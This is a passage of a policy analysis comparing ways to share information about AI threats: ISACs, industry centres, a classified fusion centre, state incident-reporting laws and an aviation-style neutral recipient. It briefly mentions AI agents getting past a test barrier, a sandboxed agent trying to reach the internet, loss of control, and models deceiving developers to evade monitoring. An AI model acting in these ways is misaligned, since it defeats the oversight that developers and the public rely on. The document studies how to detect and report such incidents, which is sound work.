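IT-ISAC argues that the government doesn't need a new centre, because AI is only one of many tools that attackers use. Nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or customised malware, and an ISAC's job is to assess every threat its members face and tell them which to deal with first. IT-ISAC already runs forums on AI threats, and the existing centres exchange information through the National Council of ISACs. If federal agencies have intelligence about AI-driven attacks, IT-ISAC writes, "there is nothing that prevents them from sharing this today".

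Under this design, a bank would send indicators to the banking ISAC and get back advice written for banks. The 2015 sharing law would protect the exchange as long as Congress keeps renewing that law. Membership fees would cover most of the cost, so the plan would need little new federal money. Indicators reveal few people's personal information. The larger ISACs also learn about some threats outside the United States through their multinational members.

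The weakness is the premise that AI is an attacker's tool. That premise fits the espionage campaign well, although someone would still have to pass Anthropic's evidence to the ISAC for each sector the hackers targeted. It doesn't fit the July incident, which involved no outside attacker and in which the most important evidence was in OpenAI's records of its own tests. A banking ISAC has no analysts who could interpret those records and few members who could use the results. IT-ISAC could hire specialists and recruit more AI developers, but it would then be building much of the AI-ISAC under another name. IT-ISAC also has a stake in the argument, since a new centre would compete with it for members and the government's attention.

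### A centre run by industry or a non-profit

AI developers could instead run the centre themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks on a small scale. The companies would fund the centre, so a dispute in Congress over immigration couldn't close it. Developers could also share information more easily with a private body, because the Stored Communications Act lets them give it the account details behind a suspicious login, though not the chats. A French or Japanese developer could join without waiting for a treaty.

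But the members would decide which warnings to release. Suppose five developers learn that a jailbreak lets criminals attack a program that hospitals use. Each developer can quietly fix its own model over the next month, but the hospitals need to know today because criminals may already have the attack code. A public warning would embarrass all five companies. Nobody on the board represents the hospitals, and no outsider can find out that the board discussed the problem.

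A non-profit independent of the companies would have no reason to protect them, but it may not get their evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine US industries and the main public databases of AI incidents, which rely on volunteer submissions. These databases often lack the details a developer would need to prevent a repeat, and most of the top contributors to the best known, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society. Wei and Heim found a better precedent in a directory of dam failures and near-failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. So a non-profit can run a threat-sharing body if industry and government both supply information, but it can't compel either to.

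### A classified AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, proposes the AI Threat Fusion Center. She calls the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 a "pickup game" in which officials and the company, lacking shared facts, made up the rules as they went. ISACs already give companies a way to discuss ordinary cyber threats, but nothing similar exists for secret intelligence about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Hersman would start with biology. She cites a test in which AI models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

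The centre would pass information in both directions between intelligence agencies and AI developers. For example, an agency might learn that a foreign laboratory is trying to make a certain toxin last longer in the air. A developer's filter that looks for the toxin's name would miss the laboratory's chemists, who would ask innocent-sounding questions about coatings and particle sizes. One of the developer's employees with a security clearance could read the intelligence in a secure room and help design a better filter. If the new filter found accounts asking those questions, the developer would report the pattern, and analysts could compare it with what spies and satellites had picked up.

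Companies would send suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, and signs that foreign states were targeting them. They wouldn't send proprietary information or logs that identify users. Hersman wants firewalls to keep regulators and police from using the data to punish anyone, and safe harbours to protect companies that share in good faith. The centre would not spy abroad or enforce the law. Companies and agencies would govern it together, share its costs and lend it staff.

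Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which the US government created in 2004 to combine what different agencies knew about terrorists. She admires its legal rules for handling information about Americans and its power to bring the intelligence agencies together. But in 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, weeks after his father had warned a US embassy about him, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the center had failed to connect the reports agencies held. In 2012 officials extended the time the center could keep records on Americans with no known link to terrorism from 180 days to as much as five years. A developer that agreed to strict privacy rules when the AI center opened would have to consider whether those rules would last.

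No other design would provide as much information about threats from hostile states. Intelligence agencies may be able to learn what a foreign group is doing with an open-weight model on the group's own computers, where no developer has a log of its use. The centre would have been a good place to investigate the espionage campaign, but it would have been less useful in July, when an American company's test caused the incident.

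The centre's scope is harder to predict. Hersman says it should fill gaps and "cannot do everything all at once", but she also wants a plan to add topics and participants quickly. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a classified body had drifted from its purpose. The centre would also be expensive to run because it would need secure rooms and classified computers.

### Mandatory reporting in California and New York

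A legal duty removes the company's choice about whether to report. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

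- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

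The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally, so it needn't include any chats. Journalists can't obtain it under the state's public-records law, but the state may forward it to the federal government. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised summary of incidents, which should be the first official indication of what has been reported under the law.

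New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report, and the public won't be able to request the reports (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The reports must contain the same information that California requires. Only the state can enforce the Act, so a customer can't sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

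New York has only just set up its AI oversight office. The governor announced the office's first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law passed in Illinois.

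Under these definitions, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the July incident. No one appears to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception trigger might apply if the models actively misled OpenAI, since the company was testing their hacking skills and not their honesty. But getting past a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive, and lawyers could dispute that for much longer than 72 hours. The definitions would exclude the espionage campaign too, because the hackers stole data and hurt nobody physically. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reaches a similar conclusion about the Act's rules on AI systems, which seem to count only damage to physical property.

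Much of this gap comes from how far a danger must develop before anyone reports it, which is one of seven dimensions Wei and Heim use to classify reporting systems. In a hospital study they cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that required reports only of major harm would cover fewer than ten of every 1,000 incidents.

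### Federal bills and a stricter proposal

Members of Congress have tried to lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would have developers report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, either loss of control or the theft of a model's parameters would count as an incident by itself. The July incident would probably qualify. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since July 23, when the House referred the bill to two committees. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

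The bill would also override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a court could strike down the federal duties but leave the ban on state rules in place, and developers might then have no duty to report to anyone. One sentence linking the ban to those duties would fix this. OpenAI's blueprint, as summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), also calls for writing the state laws into federal law and then overriding the states. So at least one leading developer seems willing to accept mandatory reporting if it has only one set of rules to follow.

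A narrower bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would require companies to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight. Commerce would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the most demanding version. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a national security risk. One claim in it might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If a programmer with no security background used the model to break into a test server, the developer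 would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even though nobody lost anything. The agency could then examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

This avoids the harm threshold and ties the definition of an incident to what the developer has promised. But the developer writes those promises, so a company that made only vague claims would have fewer incidents to report. The agency would therefore need to reject weak cases before release. The proposal also concentrates on publicly deployed models. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), most of the OpenAI agents in the July incident were copies of an unreleased research model. Ortega's duty would have missed them unless lawmakers extended it to internal use, which Ortega accepts is possible.

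### Do legal duties produce honest reports?

Mandatory reporting can bring in a lot of information. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite found that manufacturers with a legal duty to report submitted 90 percent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. Another study found that when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because companies became more careful.

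The same research shows how companies use gaps in the wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1 percent in the states that closed the loophole. Car makers have given federal safety investigators confusing answers and denied that a defect affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for that defect.

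AI developers would have a strong reason to behave the same way. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California can fine up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a forced withdrawal, reporting a jailbreak had an expected cost of $3.8 million, so staying silent would be cheaper even if the company were certain to pay the first fine. Damage to its reputation could change that calculation, as could an employee reporting the incident instead, which California's law allows. Still, fines of this size would do little to offset the risk of losing a model.

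Critics also worry about useless reports. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that sweeping rules would burden companies and might invite lawsuits. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replied that a company which had learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. That seems true of a company that fixed the problem, but if a company reported a danger and then did little about it, the report would be evidence against it.

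Mandatory reporting needs public money for the office that reads the reports, but it is less fragile than a voluntary centre because companies must still report when the office is short of staff. Even so, the office needs enough staff to read the reports for them to protect anyone. Mandatory reporting also reveals little about developers abroad, since a US state would find it hard to punish a Chinese developer with no American business. States can still share what they learn with each other, and Narayan suggests that New York could do so by sending confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

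### A neutral recipient, as in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread an approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their company, but the warning hadn't reached the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in response. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which has no power over them, to run it.

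The Aviation Safety Reporting System works in a few steps:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the person with questions.
3. They remove the name and return that part of the form, which also serves as proof that the person reported.
4. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. They add the anonymous account to a public database.

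In return, the FAA can't use the report against the person who filed it, unless it involves a crime or an accident. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA had received more than two million reports by 2023, and they revealed hazards that other sources had missed, according to Wei and Heim.

An AI version could collect the near misses that state laws leave out. Suppose an engineer notices that an agent has tried and failed three times to reach the internet from a sealed test. The engineer could describe the attempts to a neutral body, whose analysts might already have similar accounts from two other companies. The analysts could then warn every developer about the flaw in the test software without naming anyone. Such accounts needn't contain users' chats, so the risk to privacy would be small.

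The model may not transfer easily. The railway regulator copied it and had NASA run the programme, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to take part, since competition makes them secretive. Labour unions also help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

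Anonymity would also be much weaker. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft on the same routes, while only a few companies have frontier models, each with its own tools and terminology. A detailed account might quickly identify the company and then the engineer. Without special protection, an engineer could not lawfully send trade secrets or a user's chat. The body would receive little information from abroad, or about hackers whose activity no developer's employee had seen.

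Choosing who receives the reports would also be awkward. CAISI has the expertise and can't currently punish companies, but a draft federal bill would move it out of NIST and put it in charge of rules on transparency and outside audits, according to LawAI. CAISI would then be a regulator, like the FAA, and another body would have to receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation.

### How the designs compare

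| Design | Who pays | Scope | Money | Privacy | View abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ISACs | Mostly members | Clear, but weak on disobedient models | Fairly steady | Good, since members share mainly indicators | Fair, through multinational members |
| Industry or non-profit centre | Developers or donors | Members choose | Steady while members agree | Fair, with little outside oversight | Fair, if foreign companies join |
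| AI Threat Fusion Center | Government and companies | Starts with biology, likely to grow | High fixed costs and yearly budgets | Depends on firewalls that may not last | Best on hostile states, poor for sharing with foreigners |
| Mandatory reporting | Taxpayers, plus companies' legal costs | Fixed by law, so far too narrow | Duty survives cuts, analysis may not | Good, since reports are short | Weak |
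| Neutral recipient | The regulator | Broad within near misses | Depends on the regulator's budget | Best for chats, weaker for engineers' identities | Weak |

None of the five does well in every column, and some of the weaknesses come directly from the strengths.

A broad scope helps a threat-sharing body get started, because each added danger brings another supporter. A member of Congress with no interest in stolen passwords may vote for a centre that also promises to stop engineered pathogens. But each added danger also brings another agency that wants to see the reports. A developer can explain to its customers that it shares the addresses of hackers' servers with a few network defenders. It will find it harder to explain sending reports to a centre that deals with hacking, biology and elections, because it can't say who will read them. Companies may then withhold the evidence that made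 the centre seem worth having.

Secrecy creates a similar problem, because foreign staff generally can't get security clearances. A cleared employee could ask a Canadian colleague to change a filter but couldn't explain why, so the colleague might make the wrong change. Hersman proposes showing selected people a single secret when they need it, which helps with a planned project but is slow in an emergency.

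The conflict between legal duties and candour is the best documented. According to Wei and Heim, few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the two aims require opposite rules. An engineer who expects a fine will write a short report with a lawyer's help, but an investigator wants a full account, including embarrassing details. The usual answer is separate systems. The Future Society's plan, for instance, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but keep the reporting of near misses voluntary.

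Separate systems would give a company that is already unsure where to report one more place to consider. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center partly solves this problem by taking reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passing each one to the agency responsible. An AI equivalent could be a small office that only forwards reports and never analyses them. It would need firm rules on which reports may reach a regulator, because otherwise companies would treat every report as an admission of wrongdoing.

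A body funded by industry would avoid the yearly budget fight, but its funders would usually set its priorities. Giving hospitals and local governments board seats would help if they could release a warning without the developers' consent, but developers might then share less. Developers would more easily accept a public grant that pays for warnings to non-members, though it would make the body partly dependent on Congress.

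### The best case for a government-run body

A government can know things that no company or charity can. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do. An intelligence agency might also have known who employed them, which other tools they used and whom they planned to attack next. Some of that information would be too sensitive to share with an industry group, however well it was run.

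The government can also act on what it learns. Anthropic could ban the accounts and warn the victims, but it couldn't seize a server, charge a suspect or impose sanctions on a foreign company. CISA can order federal agencies to fix a dangerous flaw by a deadline, whereas an industry centre can only recommend that its members do so and has no power over software suppliers outside its membership.

The third advantage is that the government doesn't sell a competing model. If Anthropic warned that OpenAI's latest model was unsafe, OpenAI could suspect a commercial motive, and customers would have trouble judging who was right. A public analyst has no such motive, and can also warn organizations that will never be worth a company's attention, such as a rural clinic.

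Governments do have other interests. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret to use it themselves, and an administration may dislike a finding that embarrasses a favoured company. The government's power to act also makes developers nervous, particularly since the June withdrawal. But the office that reads the reports doesn't have to be the one that acts on them. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates crashes and publishes recommendations, while the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to take part in the board's investigations because it can't regulate them, and because taking part gives them access to what investigators find. The staff of an AI body built that way would have no power to withdraw a model, but the body could still receive intelligence and ask other agencies to make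 arrests or order repairs.
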